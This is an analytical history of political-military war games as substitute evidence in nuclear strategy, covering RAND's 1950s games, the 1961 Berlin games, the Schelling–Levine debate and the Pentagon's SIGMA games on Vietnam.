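# War games as substitute evidence in nuclear strategy

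## What a war game is and why nuclear strategists rely on them

A war game is an exercise in which people make decisions for opposing sides in an invented conflict, and their decisions change what happens next. The Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023) traces the modern form to Kriegsspiel, a Prussian board game for training officers, and credits games played between the world wars with part of the US Navy's later success in the Pacific. During the Cold War, American strategists adopted war games to study how the leaders of nuclear-armed states would behave in a war with each other, because they had almost no other evidence.

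The United States dropped nuclear bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear History* (2026), this remains the only use of nuclear weapons in war. Neither Japan nor any other enemy of the United States had such weapons at the time, and the Soviet Union first tested one in August 1949. Strategists therefore have one case of a government deciding to use nuclear weapons, against an enemy that could not answer in kind, and no case of two governments using them against each other. Strategists have written much about "limited" nuclear war, in which the two sides use a few weapons and stop, but *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) points out that no such war has taken place.

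Crises that stopped short of nuclear war, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, provide evidence only up to the point where they stopped. In *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, Averch and Lavin (1964), who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization with close ties to the US Air Force, argued that a historian sees a crisis from outside and cannot properly say what a leader should have done with the time and information available. A scenario writer invents both sides' moves, so neither side can surprise him. In a game, someone else makes the enemy's moves. The economist Thomas Schelling was defending games inside RAND on much the same ground that year. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, still recommend games for studying rare events where evidence is hard to observe.

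### How a game runs

The Hoover Institution lists four features of a war game: human players, a scenario that immerses them, rules they must follow, and outcomes that depend on what they do. A computer simulation of combat has no human players. GAO's *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), an audit for the US Congress, also distinguishes war games from military exercises, which move real troops and equipment. The audit treats the tabletop exercise as one kind of war game. Others use that term more loosely for a discussion in which participants say how they would respond to an unfolding scenario, often with no live opponent.

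Nuclear strategists mostly use the political-military game, in which players act as heads of government and their advisers. The Blue team plays one's own side, usually the United States and its allies, and the Red team plays the adversary. A staff called Control writes the scenario, rules on the results of moves and plays everyone not represented by a team.

Much of the interest in war games is in escalation, an increase in a conflict's violence or geographical spread. Strategists classify nuclear weapons by intended target. Tactical weapons are for the battlefield, theater weapons are for targets across a region, and strategic weapons are for an adversary's homeland. These labels are based on the user's intent and are little help in predicting how the people attacked would see the strike.

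In an invented crisis with two moves, Control hands both teams an opening scenario. Red's army has seized a port in Sarenia, a small ally of Blue. Blue has a brigade two days away by sea and tactical nuclear weapons in storage in a neighboring country. Each team debates its first move in a separate room. Blue's president wants the port back, but Blue's general doubts that one brigade can take it. After two hours, they write that Blue will sail the brigade, demand a withdrawal within a week, and take some warheads out of storage where Red's satellites will see them, as a warning. Red, knowing none of this, writes that it will hold the port, offer talks, and fire on any warship that comes within fifty miles.

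Control then decides what each move achieves. This step is called adjudication, and it may rest on judgment, fixed rules or a computer model. Control rules that Red's missiles sink two transports and that the rest of the brigade gets ashore. It also adds an event that neither team caused, in which Sarenia's government falls and its successor begs Blue for help. Both teams receive an updated scenario, dated ten days later. For its second move, Blue asks to fire one tactical nuclear weapon at the missile batteries. Red, having watched the warheads leave storage, puts its own nuclear forces on alert. Control stops play there and brings everyone together for a closing discussion, where Blue learns that Red took the movement of the warheads as preparation for an attack and that nobody on the Red team had considered that it might be a warning.

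Real games take longer and involve more written material. *The Political Exercise* (Bloomfield, 1961) describes a game that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran in September 1960 about a revolt against a pro-Western government in a poor country. Each team had seven members, mostly well-known diplomats and scholars, and Control had two umpires and five consultants. The teams made four moves over three days. Each move took about a third of a day, and Control worked out the new situation between moves. The teams could communicate only in writing, through the umpires. On the fourth morning, everyone met to critique the game. According to the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), the Pentagon's SIGMA games on Vietnam followed the same cycle.

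### Scenario input and player choice

The events of the Sarenia crisis came from three sources. The designers wrote in the seizure of the port and the fall of the government, which are called scenario inputs. Control ruled that the transports were sunk. The players chose to move the warheads and then, after Control had twice made their position worse, to ask for a nuclear strike. A report that the crisis "reached the nuclear threshold in under two weeks" doesn't distinguish between these sources. Free play is play in which the teams, not a script, decide what happens next. Most political-military games mix free play with scenario input, and the mixture matters a good deal for what anyone can conclude.

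In the MIT game, both teams kept avoiding a military confrontation. The umpires wanted to study the use or withholding of force, so between the third and fourth moves they advanced the game by thirty days and told both teams that their positions would erode badly unless they at least seriously considered sending troops. The game ended in hostilities. Bloomfield acknowledges that the umpires "deliberately fabricated" this turning point, though one umpire thought the same thing would have happened anyway with more playing time. That may be true, but for three of the four moves the players' own choices pointed away from war, and a one-line account of the outcome would give the opposite impression.

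A game's structure can also influence players' decisions when no umpire intervenes. In the three RAND games that Averch and Lavin analyzed, all set in Europe in the late 1960s, Red and Blue could communicate only through formal notes and "hot line" messages that Control screened. They had no ambassadors to sound each other out and no agents whose words they could disown. With only these channels, a note sent without a military move looked weak. Teams backed their notes with military moves, which the other side read as willingness to escalate. Control also played every third country, and this caused problems too. In one game, Blue got no reply from an important country while Red heard that the same country was wavering. Both teams drew conclusions that proved wrong because Control then used the country to keep the game going.

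Averch and Lavin left open whether the games escalated further than real governments would have in a European crisis, where both superpowers had so much at stake. But they thought real escalation might be much slower, since governments have more diplomatic options at each step than the players had.

### Four uses, two of them as evidence

A training game succeeds if its players learn something, and it hardly matters whether a real crisis would have gone the same way. Anderson (2022) argues in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations* that senior American officials, especially civilians, should play through simulated nuclear crises because policymakers dwell on hardware and neglect the psychology of deterrence. A teacher may even slant a game to get a lesson across. Tecott (2022) observes in *Article Review 157* that a designer who wants to make players more worried about nuclear escalation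 may build a very different game from a scholar who wants to measure the risk of it.

Other games are used to find possibilities that nobody had listed. If a Red team closes a strait that no planner had worried about, the planners can then study that strait, and the idea's merit doesn't depend on how it came up. Averch and Lavin limited their own games to roughly this role. They called crisis games poor predictors and, taken alone, doubtful sources of conclusions, but useful for producing hypotheses that analysts could test by other means.

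A war game starts to count as evidence when people use it to test a plan, because they want to know whether the plan would work outside the game. Yuna Wong of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, warned in 2023 that "wargames can't prove anything and they can't validate anything," as Seapower reported. Her warning matters most when a plan succeeds, since the result shows only that the plan survived one Red team on one day. A failure shows at least one way the plan might fail, provided that Red's response and Control's rulings were believable.

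The most demanding use of a war game is to estimate what would happen, such as whether a president would fire first or whether a limited strike would stay limited. The game then substitutes directly for the missing history, so the players' choices have to resemble those of real leaders closely enough to support a forecast. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, complain that people often confuse exploratory games with games that can answer a specific question. An official can easily make this mistake by citing a striking move from a game meant to generate ideas as evidence of what Russia would do.

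The Hoover Institution holds that war games do not predict what will happen in a crisis but can explain how and why an outcome came about. Tecott thinks this distinction is hard to maintain, and she has a point, because anyone who learns what causes a behavior also learns something about when to expect it. But she is defending only forecasts of what is likely, drawn from well-designed games repeated many times, and she is also skeptical of confident predictions from a single game.

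### Internal and external validity

In social science, internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that one thing caused another within the study itself. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the study, which for these games means in a real crisis.

Suppose researchers want to know whether hypersonic weapons, which are very fast maneuvering missiles, make nuclear war more likely. Goldblum and Reddie would run the same crisis many times, give the missiles to the players in half the games, and assign players to the two halves at random. If nuclear first strikes are clearly more common in the games with the missiles, the researchers have good grounds for saying that the missiles caused the difference in those games. Having such grounds is called internal validity, and a single game has very little of it, however distinguished the players, because there is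 nothing to compare it with.

Repeating a game does not show whether a real cabinet would react as the players did. Rautenbach argues in *Play to prevent* that games have more external validity than surveys or interviews because players compete, face the consequences of their choices and decide over several turns. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues add that experienced officials resemble real decision-makers more closely than the usual survey sample does. Tecott grants that games may be better evidence than surveys but doubts that this is enough. It is still a leap to assume that people would think and act as they did in a conference room when the real stakes are the destruction of cities and millions of deaths. Players' behavior may also be specific to the path to war that the designers chose.

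Averch and Lavin had made similar concessions in 1964. Their players lacked the emotional pressure of a real crisis and the background of real officials, and no bureaucracy could resist or water down their decisions. But Averch and Lavin also noted that haste, narrow focus and a refusal to look at alternatives are common in real crises, so a game that produces them is not necessarily unrealistic.

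### What to ask of any game

CNA's *Wargame Pathologies* (2004) grew out of discussions with the US Naval War College about how professional games fail. It divides a game into ten elements, including its objectives, scenario, rules, participants, analysis and audience. For nuclear games, six questions cover most of what can go wrong.

1. Who played? Senior officials, retired officers and students bring different habits to the table, and the Red team needs as much scrutiny as Blue. Averch and Lavin admitted that their Red players could not reproduce the values of Soviet leaders and suggested recruiting specialists on the Soviet Union.

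2. What did the designers write in? This includes the instructions to players as well as the plot. At MIT, Bloomfield's Soviet team had orders to be realistic, while the American team was free to ignore what the administration of the day would probably have done. Its choices are therefore poor evidence about that administration.

3. What did Control forbid? A team that cannot talk privately to its enemy, or whose offer Control blocks, may escalate for want of anything else to do. Tecott warns that adjudicators often work in haste and out of sight, and sometimes push a game where they want it to go without admitting it.

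4. How often did anyone run it? Goldblum and Reddie say that designers generally run traditional games once, and that a single run gives "a" possible future and not the most likely one. When Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, set out to build a game that they could rerun with key variables changed, that was still unusual for a political-military game.

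5. What record survives? The best are very full. The *SIGMA I-66 Final Report* and its companion volumes contain the scenarios, the team messages and a transcript of the senior players' closing discussion. At the other extreme is a remark to a journalist, and the Hoover Institution notes that organizations have leaked results, and even changed the rules, when it helped their cause.

6. Can anyone compare the game with a real outcome? Historians can set the SIGMA games beside the war in Vietnam. For a nuclear exchange no such event exists, and the most that anyone can check is whether players behaved like leaders in the crises that did occur. Averch and Lavin tried this, and found that their Red teams answered Blue blow for blow more often than the Soviet Union had done in practice.

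## The RAND games of the 1950s and the Berlin games of 1961

In the mid-1950s, two divisions of the RAND Corporation each built a game about the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union and called it the Cold War Game. RAND's mathematicians wanted a device for testing strategies. The social scientists thought the mathematicians' design was ridiculous and built their own. Players went to nuclear war more than once in the mathematicians' game but never in the social scientists' game. The political scientist John Emery reconstructed both games from RAND's archives in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, and he thinks the realism of the social scientists' game explains the difference.

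### The mathematicians' game

Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, described war-gaming as a substitute for experiments that nobody could carry out, such as dropping bombs on armies and factories. He reasoned that if one player followed a set American strategy and the others reacted as their countries would, the outcome should predict the strategy's results. The game therefore needed fixed rules, so that RAND could replay it, and players who did not improvise. Helmer wanted political experts to help set up the model but not to play. He compared a player to "something like an analogue computer" that takes in stimuli and produces decisions.

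Each player represented a center of power instead of a single state, and together the players managed nineteen countries. Every country had a simple economy of five commodities. Players traded, made alliances and tried to take control of more countries. They could also use underground organizations to sabotage armies, start strikes or overthrow governments. The military rules covered foreign bases, peacetime deployments, and conventional and atomic war. Players recorded their decisions with pegs and chips on boards that everyone else could see. The main game lasted two weeks.

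A table in the rules fixed the damage from a hydrogen-bomb attack. If the attacker had not been hit earlier that year and the target had not been hit the year before, the target lost 50 percent of its capital, 30 percent of its population and 30 percent of its military forces. Otherwise it lost 30, 15 and 15 percent. A third level of damage, at 60, 40 and 30 percent, applied regardless of earlier attacks. When several attacks hit a country in one year, only the largest loss counted.

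In an early round, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and the player running an invented Middle Eastern power then occupied both countries. The final round started from what was then the present day and covered about two years of game time before ending in atomic war. The only political scientist among the players complained that the game allowed no real political action. Helmer replied that it was full of threats, bribes, intrigue and subversion, and that he had never aimed at realism in detail.

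### The social scientists' game

Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and two colleagues assigned each government to specialists on that country and let them do nearly anything the government could do. A player wrote down a move, dated it, and told a referee whom to inform. The referee decided whether the move was feasible, and could leak part of it, or a false version, to the other teams. The referee could also go back to an earlier move and have the teams play it differently. A committee called Nature added events outside any government's control, such as famines, riots, new inventions and the deaths of important people. In later games, Control took over the roles of both the referee and Nature.

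RAND ran this game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two rounds took a few days each and served mainly to work out the design. In the third, a dozen staff members gave about half their time for four weeks. The fourth took up nearly all of April 1956 for its thirteen team members, including three senior foreign service officers from the State Department. The game had American, Soviet and Western European teams. The foreign teams were supposed to act as they expected the real governments would, but the American team could try whatever strategy it thought best.

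According to Emery, the Soviet team modernized its forces while following a "peaceful" foreign policy, with no sensational acts of aggression. This divided the Western allies. The European players did not want to pay for new weapons until they knew the weapons would make sense, and they became more aware of how many people an atomic war in Europe would kill. The French government kept changing, which exasperated the Americans. These quarrels led to an analysis of how the United States might share nuclear weapons with its allies, which the social scientists considered one of the game's most useful products.

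No team used a nuclear weapon. W. P. Davison, a RAND colleague, wrote in 1958 that the players had acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility." Players who had called for bold policies in print and criticized Western leaders as timid were just as cautious once they had to decide.

### Why the two games ended differently

Nuclear war was against the interests of the players in both games, so Emery reasons that if self-interest or fear of retaliation were enough to produce restraint, both groups should have shown it. Only the social scientists did. He attributes the difference to the realistic roles and long debate in their game, which he thinks engaged the players' emotions and, through them, a moral intuition about mass killing. The mathematicians' game represented the dead as a percentage in a table. Emery found no explicit moral argument in the records of either game, however.

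Emery admits that it's "not certain" why the mathematicians' players used nuclear weapons so readily. They may not have taken the game seriously, or they may have been testing how far the rules would let them go. RAND recorded the whole two-week game, but when Emery did his research, RAND had no machine that could play the recordings.

The mathematicians' rules suggest a simpler explanation. At the ordinary levels of damage, a first strike destroyed half of the enemy's capital, while the victim could destroy only 30 percent in return. The retaliation also killed half as large a share of the population as the first strike. A player who expected war therefore had a strong reason to start it, whatever he felt about the casualties.

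The social scientists' rules, by contrast, discouraged nuclear attacks. A referee could reject a move that did not fit a nation's past conduct or the legal limits on its leaders, and he would probably have rejected a surprise hydrogen-bomb attack. Emery reports no such veto, but players who knew the rule had little reason to attempt one. They may also have had little occasion to, since the Soviet team avoided aggression and the Americans did not face the sort of military defeat that might make a president consider nuclear weapons. Diplomats and area specialists might also have behaved differently from the mathematicians' players under any rules.

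Emery may still be right about emotion. Davison's description fits his account, though Davison was writing about his own colleagues' project. But the comparison is not the strong test Emery calls it, because the two games differed in players, rules, secrecy and plot as well as realism.

### Schelling, Berlin and the nuclear signal

The social scientists' game had more influence outside RAND than inside it. Davison took it to MIT, where it interested Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran the 1960 game there. Thomas Schelling helped design the MIT format, and in 1961 he brought it to the Kennedy administration.

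The 1961 games were about Berlin. The western half of the city was an enclave deep inside East Germany, and the Soviet Union and its allies had far larger conventional forces around it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been threatening its status since late 1958. In July 1961, President Kennedy read a paper by Schelling on how the United States might use nuclear weapons in a fight over the city. The historian Francis Gavin examines the paper in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026). Schelling thought the Soviets would not believe an early threat of all-out nuclear attack. He also saw little point in using nuclear weapons to win a battle in Germany, since the fighting would either pause or escalate into general war. He wanted the United States to plan for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining," in which a few nuclear explosions would show Soviet leaders that the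 risk of general war was rising. Any damage to the target would be incidental. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, noted that the paper had made a "deep impression" on the president.

The plan depended on Soviet leaders understanding the explosion as a message. A game with two teams in separate rooms seemed a good way to explore that kind of problem, because each team would have to work out what the other meant by its actions.

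On 22 August, nine days after East Germany began closing the border in Berlin, Paul Nitze, the assistant secretary of defense for international security affairs, invited officials to a weekend game that RAND would prepare (Nitze, 1961, *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation*). He worried that people inside or outside the government would misread the exercise if they heard of it, so he gave it the cover title "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning." The proposed participants included Bundy, the White House aide Carl Kaysen, the former secretary of state Dean Acheson, and Henry Kissinger, then a young Harvard professor. They also included Jeffrey Kitchen of the State Department, who had been on the American team in RAND's fourth round in 1956. Schelling was to observe and administer the game.

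Nitze's plan called for Red and Blue teams of no more than four people each. A scenario would take them to a point where some military step was about to happen or had begun. The game would then follow the same cycle as Bloomfield's, with four sessions. In each session, both teams would write a strategy covering their immediate moves, the enemy moves they expected, and their response to each. Control would then give each team its own version of the results. After the fourth session, the teams would see each other's papers and separately judge the likely outcome before the closing discussion.

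The plan gave Control a lot of power. Control had to force the pace to fit a crisis into a long weekend, and its military rulings only needed to be plausible and to help "guide the game." The teams were to explore what each side could do by finding the best strategies they could for its aims, rather than predict or imitate real Soviet or American behavior. Nitze cautioned that a single game "could not prove much" and that the players should agree beforehand not to take its course of events too seriously.

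### What happened in the Berlin games

The Hoover Institution's catalog entry *Berlin Crisis Game, 1961* (1961) dates the first game to 8–11 September, with four moves and about four players on each team. It also lists a memorandum from a second game, held at Camp David from 29 September to 1 October. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs the Hoover Institution's war-gaming program, describes a single game at Camp David less than a month after the Wall went up, so she may be combining the two. In her account, Kissinger was among the players, and a domestic episode quickly grew into a superpower confrontation. The game involved some conventional fighting but no nuclear war, and it stopped close to the status quo with both sides thinking they had won.

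A veteran of these and similar games in the early 1960s described them to WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster. A typical scenario began with an uprising in East Germany. Soviet forces moved in and took over Berlin, where the United States had about 7,000 troops and Britain and France had 5,000 or 6,000 more. Blue then had to rescue or reinforce those troops. It might send a column up the autobahn with orders to clear any obstacle and return fire. Each side tried to leave the next dangerous move to the other.

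The designers had expected these situations to escalate easily. The veteran's first game was supposed to study what happened at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range nuclear bombers, because the designers assumed the war would turn nuclear very quickly. But "after many, many games," he said, nothing much had ever happened there. Control fed the teams false information about each other to provoke them, but this rarely worked. Red preferred to confront the Americans with East German troops instead of Soviet ones, since both teams treated direct fighting between American and Soviet soldiers as the start of a war.

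This restraint is better evidence than the restraint in RAND's social science game. The Berlin players did face a military crisis, and they held back even though Control pushed them to be more aggressive, so Control's influence cannot explain their restraint. In Bloomfield's MIT game, the umpires pushed for force and the players used it. The main weakness of the Berlin evidence is that Americans also played Red. The veteran thought that high officials were too cautious to do in a game what they would consider reckless in life, and that they expected the Soviets to be much like themselves. If he was right, Red's caution shows what American officials believed about Soviet leaders but is weak evidence about the leaders themselves. He hoped the games suggested that real escalation is hard to start, but he was confident only about the Americans who had played.

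The games therefore barely tested Schelling's idea of a nuclear signal. A Red team could interpret a demonstration shot only if Blue fired one, and play rarely came close to any nuclear use. The games did show that officials did not readily turn to nuclear weapons, even in a crisis that resembled the one Schelling had written about and with no real lives at risk.

Nitze, who had sponsored the games, later rejected the idea of a nuclear signal altogether. In a 1983 interview that Gavin quotes, he asked what the other side was supposed to do after a demonstrative strike. If the United States used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, and the United States would answer with twelve, until somebody decided that the point was to strike first with everything. He called it "a mug's game." Gavin largely agrees. He argues that the Soviets might mistake the signal for the start of a general attack,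 and that a president who foresaw this would have reason either to strike massively at the outset or never to strike at all.

Gavin does not present Nitze's view as a lesson of the Berlin games, and Nitze was speaking 22 years later. His objection is also an argument about how a Soviet leader would reason, which a game with almost no nuclear use could not have settled.

### Levine's objections and Schelling's reply

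In 1964, three RAND analysts argued about the value of such games in drafts they circulated through the office mail. Robert Levine attacked crisis games, and Schelling and William Jones defended them. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) recounts that Levine thought the issues still mattered in 1991 and published the whole exchange. RAND issued it as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991). Averch and Lavin list Levine among the participants in RAND's crisis games and name Jones as one of the principals of the series.

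Levine worried mainly that players would come to treat a game's scenario as probable. The designer picks one plausible scenario out of a great many, and after living inside it for several days, the players find it more real than the scenarios nobody played. He also complained that games combine "ersatz history" with "ersatz people." The events depart from anything that has happened, and the players do not share the characteristics of the leaders they stand in for, so even the hypotheses that a game suggests may be biased. Finally, he warned that if a report words a game result so that readers could mistake it for a confirmed policy conclusion, there is a good chance that some of them will do so.

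Jones answered the complaint about invented history by saying that a designer can start from today's newspapers, add the weapons of a few years from now, and get a perfectly usable scenario. He pointed out that the Arab-Israeli conflict and the dispute between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus would probably still be going on in 1970. He was right about both, but a game needs a particular crisis, and predicting one is much harder than predicting that a quarrel will last. Jones claimed only that he could think of worse methods, such as refighting the last war.

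Schelling defended games on different grounds. He held that a game needed at least two separate centers of decision that could not listen to each other's planning or see all of each other's information. Such groups will misunderstand each other, misjudge threats and fail to get their intentions across, and he thought that one person or a single team could not produce these failures by analysis. He compared the problem to a picture with a face hidden in it. The person who drew the face can't help seeing it, so the only way to learn how hard it is to find is to show the picture to somebody else. Similarly, a planner who designs a warning can't judge how clear it is to others, because he already knows what it means.

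He gave the argument its best-known form in a 1987 essay, which the Conversable Economist blog (2020) quotes at length. By then he had also had a part in Proud Prophet, a large Pentagon game of 1983. He wrote that games motivate people and let them try out policies they would not yet want to propose seriously, but that ordinary analysis could in principle produce the same insights. Analysis cannot, however, get around what he jokingly called an impossibility theorem. However rigorous or imaginative a person is, he cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him." In a game, an opponent in another room can do some of those things.

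In one of the Berlin games, American, British, French and German players tested an agreement that divided a crisis into three stages, with decisions made in advance for each stage. The veteran who spoke to WGBH recalled that the players stopped arguing about what to do next and used the same arguments to dispute which stage they were in. Players also learned that speed could matter more than size, since a platoon that arrived within a day might do what would take a company by the third day. An analyst could have thought of either point at his desk, but the allied governments had agreed on the three stages without foreseeing the dispute over stages.

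Schelling was right about this use of games, but it has a limit, which Levine's phrase "ersatz people" suggests. The opposing player can contribute only ideas that occur to him, and an American playing a Soviet leader may miss the same things as the Americans on the Blue team.

The reply does not answer Levine's main worry, though. A surprising move by the opponent shows what Blue overlooked, but not whether a Soviet commander would be likely to make it. The hidden-face analogy comes closest to a claim about likelihood, because it concerns how easily people miss something. But one viewer who misses the face shows only that a person can miss it, and a game played once likewise shows only that a team can overlook a move.

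Nitze's plan for the Berlin game had conceded most of this in 1961, when it asked players not to take the course of events too seriously. They seem to have done so anyway. Schneider says that when the Cuban missile crisis came in October 1962, players talked about how influential Camp David had been, and that they took its lessons "straight to the Cuban Missile Crisis." If so, a weekend's play helped shape how officials handled the crisis. The crisis ended without a war, but the outcome could not show whether the lessons were sound.

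## The SIGMA games on Vietnam, 1962 to 1967

Historians can compare the SIGMA games, unlike the Berlin games, with an actual war. The Pentagon ran ten of them between 1962 and 1967, all on Southeast Asia, and in 1965 the United States went to war in Vietnam. In both of the 1964 games, American bombing failed to make North Vietnam back down. Six months after the second game, President Lyndon Johnson's government began a very similar bombing campaign, with several of the players still in office.

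The games have since become famous for their predictions. The Hoover Institution credits them with the right dates for the start of the bombing and the landing of US Marines at Da Nang, an air base in South Vietnam. The dates are the weakest part of the record. The finding about bombing is much stronger, although other officials had reached it in writing before the games.

### The series and its players

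A 1954 agreement had split Vietnam between a communist North, governed from Hanoi, and a South, governed from Saigon and supported by the United States. In 1960 the North's leaders began an armed rebellion in the South, and Americans called the rebels the Viet Cong. South Vietnamese generals overthrew and killed President Ngo Dinh Diem in November 1963. Seven governments held power in Saigon during 1964, while the Viet Cong roughly doubled in strength.

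The Joint War Games Agency ran the SIGMA games for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that each game took almost 1,000 hours of work to design and run. The earliest was about Laos, Vietnam's neighbor, but the fighting in the game spread to Vietnam. The catalog entry for the *SIGMA I-62 Final Report* lists two teams of about four players each, and four moves. The Red team said afterward that it had set out to win even if that took years, whereas the Blue team seemed to want only to avoid losing. The lesson drawn was that American troops sent into such a situation "will be there for some time."

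Jacquelyn Schneider told a Hoover Institution panel in 2024 that the Pentagon had scheduled the 1963 game for 31 October, the day before the coup against Diem. Her team has not found a record of the game. The agency ran two games in 1964, in April and September, and tested bombing again in 1965. The games of 1966 and 1967 were about how to bring North Vietnam to negotiate. Senior officials played SIGMA I-66 in September 1966. The *SIGMA I-66 Final Report* shows that Blue and Control still disagreed about whether and when bombing might produce a truce, and that Control thought American public opinion might matter more than Blue had allowed.

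The players of SIGMA II-64, the September game, were very senior. The blog post *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* (2009) lists McGeorge Bundy, still the national security adviser; his brother William, the assistant secretary of state for the Far East; John McCone, the director of the CIA; Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defense; and two of the Joint Chiefs, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force. Wheeler apparently took part every day, but McCone went to only one session. His former assistant recalled that McCone "hated all war games" and went because the other senior officials would be there.

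### The idea under test

Both 1964 games tested a proposal by Walt Rostow, who directed policy planning at the State Department. Rostow argued that a credible threat to bomb North Vietnam's industry would make its leader, Ho Chi Minh, call off the Viet Cong, because Ho was no longer a guerrilla with nothing to lose. On 17 March 1964, Johnson ordered the armed forces to be ready to begin "graduated" pressure on the North at thirty days' notice. The United States would start with limited strikes and increase them until Hanoi gave in. This approach drew partly on Schelling's ideas about signaling.

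Robert Johnson of the State Department had already led twelve officials from several agencies in a study of the proposal to bomb North Vietnam. They finished on 1 March 1964, five weeks before the first of that year's games. According to *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a history that the CIA analyst Harold Ford wrote for the agency, they expected bombing to damage the North's economy without ending the war in the South. At best, Hanoi might reduce its support for the Viet Cong for a while, which would give Saigon some time to improve. Ford's *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* adds that the group thought Hanoi cared more about ruling all of Vietnam than about its factories, and would answer escalation with escalation.

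### SIGMA I-64, April 1964

The first 1964 game ran from 6 to 9 April. The catalog entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* describes a three-sided, two-move game with about fifteen players on each team. Blue played the United States and South Vietnam, Red played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and Yellow played China. The control team decided results by judgment. Most players were lieutenant colonels, colonels, brigadier generals and civilians of similar rank.

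Ford, who played in the game, recalls that Blue included "some true believers in victory through airpower." Blue bombed the North more and more heavily. Red took the damage and sent more troops into the South, where Saigon's position kept getting worse. In a scenario update dated 22 July 1964, Ho Chi Minh flew to New York in peasant dress and addressed the United Nations in fluent English. He showed the delegates photographs, some of them faked, of civilians killed by American bombs.

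By the end, Blue's only remaining choices were to expand the war against the North and risk a massive Chinese intervention, as had happened in Korea in 1950, or to start pulling back and lose prestige. The game stopped without a decision.

LeMay attended the critique on the last day and furiously charged that somebody had rigged the game. Nothing in Ford's accounts supports that, but the game did have a weakness. Red chose to send troops south, while Control decided how much the bombs destroyed and how well the North could carry on afterward. The bombing therefore failed partly because Control ruled that it did, and a player who disagreed had no way to test the ruling.

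One of the most quoted judgments from the 1964 games is also narrower than it seems. Schneider and Ganz quote a game director who thought that North Vietnam could probably absorb "any quantity of punishment" that South Vietnam could then deliver by air and commando raids. Because he was writing only about South Vietnam's forces, LeMay could have agreed with him and still believed that American heavy bombers would do better.

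Ford and another CIA officer who had played made the opposite complaint. In a memorandum of 16 April to McCone, they wrote that "facile assumptions" about bombing had been widespread among the players. They argued that the Viet Cong drew most of their strength from the South, so cutting off Northern help would not assure victory. They also thought the game had seriously understated how much the American public, Congress and foreign governments would object to the war. As far as Ford knows, nobody responded to the memorandum.

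### SIGMA II-64, September 1964

H. R. McMaster, a retired general and historian of the war, told the Hoover Institution panel that the game was set up by a Colonel Lincoln, who headed the social sciences department at West Point. Other accounts treat it as a test of Rostow's idea, which makes it easy to assume that Rostow's office designed it. The *Sigma II-64 final report* lists the Joint War Games Agency as its author. The simplest reading is that Lincoln directed a game that belonged to the agency.

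The agency dropped the Chinese team and kept only Blue and Red. In the game, the American president sent a Marine expeditionary force to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965, and American aircraft struck the North on 2 April. By 15 April Blue had seen no sign that Hanoi was stopping its offensive. Viet Cong attacks had increased, and the communist forces in Laos, until then quiet, had become active. Blue had to choose between bombing less, bombing more and trying something else. According to the CIA history, the game ended in another stalemate.

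Robert Myers, one of the CIA's players, concluded that bombing the North would have only a limited effect and that sending as many as five American divisions "would not materially change the situation." *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* quotes a magazine article in which McMaster describes the outcome more fully, though he combines the two games. In his account, specialists on Southeast Asia played the North Vietnamese government. They responded to limited bombing by moving large numbers of regular soldiers into the South's Central Highlands, which forced the United States to send troops of its own. The enemy had safe areas in neighboring countries, needed few supplies and avoided battles it might lose.

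### How good were the forecasts?

The most cited forecast is the game's Marine deployment of 26 February, because Marines did land at Da Nang on 8 March 1965. Ford's history for the CIA credits it to the officer who played the president. Wikipedia's article on the game places it in the opening scenario, which would make it the designers' guess. The game's dates support Wikipedia's version, because the Hoover panel's script, which follows the game's documents, describes the strikes of 2 April as Blue's initial bombing campaign, five weeks after the Marines went in.

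Even if Ford is right, the forecast is less impressive than it looks. The players and designers worked for the government whose next step they were guessing, and that government was already planning for such deployments. In May 1964 the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, had told Johnson that plans for any action against the North must allow for sending at least seven divisions to Southeast Asia. The forecast also matches the real landing only loosely. The *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 5*, from the Defense Department's secret history of the war, describes that landing as two battalions with orders to strengthen the defenses of one air base.

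The forecast of 500,000 American troops is harder to trace to a particular game. McMaster writes that "the game" ended after five years of fighting with that many troops in South Vietnam, but he does not say which game. The Hoover Institution attributes the figure to the series as a whole. Ford does not mention it in either of his accounts of the 1964 games, and Hoover says a typical game covered two to four months of simulated time, far too short for a five-year war. Control might have added a long-range projection at the end of a game. Without a named game and a document, though, nobody can tell whether the number came from play, from the scenario or from somebody's remark in the closing discussion.

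| Forecast | Where it came from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US Marines go to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965 (II-64) | Probably scenario input, though the CIA history credits a player | Right, ten days early |
| US bombing of the North starts on 2 April 1965 (II-64) | Apparently a result of play, in a game built to test bombing | Right, a month late |
| Bombing does not reduce Viet Cong attacks (II-64) | Result of play, including Control's rulings | Right |
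| North Vietnam answers bombing with more troops in the South (I-64) | Result of play, by Red's choice | Right |
| The United States reaches a stalemate (both games) | Result of play, including Control's rulings | Right for the years of gradual bombing |
| 500,000 US troops after five years | Not traceable to a particular game | Right |
| Large protests in the United States | Not traceable; two I-64 players thought the game understated opposition | Right |
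| Ho Chi Minh addresses the UN in New York in July 1964 (I-64) | Scenario input | Wrong |
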